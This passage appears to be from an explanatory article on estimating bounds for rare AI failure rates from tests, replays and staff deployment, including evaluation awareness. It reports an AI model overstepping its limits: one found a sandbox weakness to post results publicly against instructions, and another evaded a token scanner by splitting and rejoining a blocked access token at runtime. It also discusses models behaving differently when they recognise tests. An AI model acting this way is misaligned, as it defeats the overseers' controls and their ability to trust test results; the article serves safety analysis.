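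Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools can change the outside world and cause real harm. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model trying to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, that share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

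### Kinds of failure that nobody was looking for

Counting 20 known behaviours puts no bound on how often other behaviours occur. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of the conversations to look for new ones. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds.

They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any kind above a certain rate, which allows 0.5% for each of the ten. A kind that should appear 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The bound for each kind is therefore

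upper bound = 20 / n

With 700,000 answers, the bound is about 1 in 35,000. This is almost seven times weaker than the rule of three would give, because the audit may miss any kind of failure that appears only a few times. Ten kinds of failure, each just below the bound, could together affect 1 in 3,500 answers.

The audit found no new kind of behaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations, but the bound assumes that the audit catches everything that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit found the calculator behaviour when the researchers later ran it on replayed conversations for GPT-5.1. That behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was fairly common, so finding it doesn't show that the audit would catch a subtler one, particularly one that the model conceals in its written reasoning.

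### What OpenAI's own staff encountered

A developer can also give a model to its own staff and learn from their use of it before releasing it publicly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company did this with a model built to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results. Earlier models in the same situation had given up.

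In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token, a code that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step looked acceptable by itself, so a control that checked one action at a time couldn't detect the plan.

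OpenAI writes that its existing evaluations had not caught these failures, and that tests meant for models that work for shorter periods may miss them. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is weak evidence about other failures, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents.

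It also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. Calculating a bound on the rate of serious failures would also require the number of sessions and the share of such failures that the monitor detects, and the account gives neither. For example, with 10,000 independent sessions and a monitor that detects 90% of serious failures, the bound would be 1 in 3,000 sessions.

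The limited release was still useful because it revealed the problem while only a few people had access. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in 2011 that one option is to set a less strict requirement for the early use of a system whose reliability nobody can yet show. They stressed that this is a political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers shouldn't disguise it by overstating their evidence.

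### Why a measured rate may not last

A bound from tests or past use holds for future use only if P(x), the probability of each input, and q(x), its elicitation probability, stay the same.

| What changes | Which assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Users ask for new things, or share a way to break the model | P(x) is the same in future use |
| Tasks become longer or involve new tools | The tested demands are of the same kind as future ones |
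| The developer changes the model's standing instructions | q(x) stays constant over time |
| The model recognises tests and behaves differently in them | q(x) is the same in tests and in use |

Even a small change in users or tasks can outweigh a huge record. Suppose a share δ of future requests is of a kind that never occurred in the past. In the worst case the model fails on all of them, so the bound becomes approximately

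upper bound = 3/n + δ

With a billion fully checked uses, 3/n is 3 in a billion. If one future request in a million is of a new kind, the bound rises to about one in a million, more than 300 times higher. Collecting more requests of the old kind doesn't help, because it leaves δ unchanged.

Changes in use seem to matter much less for fairly common behaviours. In OpenAI's study, if only the conversations had differed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of 2.5. That comparison covers two similar models released a few months apart, and it can't show what would happen to failures too rare to appear in the sample.

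Conditions that nobody records can change too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors jammed the signals, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without failure would not have revealed this dependence if the signals had always been available.

Failure rates can also vary while the same model stays in service. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behaviour, the measured rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during that time may explain part of this variation.

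### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Williams and colleagues have since measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any discussion of how others would check or score its work. The table compares real use with two groups of tests, one for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and one for reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task).

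| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning considers checking or scoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% | 76% |

The effect on the bound is the same as that of undetected failures. Suppose a model recognises a share w of n tests and never fails on those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other tests can reveal a failure, so if none does, the bound is

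upper bound = 3 / (n · (1 − w))

Suppose GPT-5.2 had passed 10,000 scheming tests without a failure. If it recognised only the 26.8% in which its reasoning mentions a test, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.04%. If it recognised 99.99%, only one test would be informative, which is too few for a useful bound. The 26.8% figure for w is probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down. The 99.99% figure is probably too high for this purpose, because the copies were asked directly and could read the whole conversation. A model that recognises a test also doesn't always act differently.

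The formula also holds only if the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical. Recognition varied greatly between tests. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 44% of runs of one test about sabotaging safety research, but in none of the runs of several others. If a model recognises mainly the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, the remaining tests provide little evidence about serious harm, however many there are.

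Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, because GPT-5.2 identified them as tests about as often as it mistook real conversations for tests. But they contain only situations that past users created. To learn what a model would do with a rare opportunity to cause serious harm, a tester usually has to stage one, and the model may recognize the test because it is staged.
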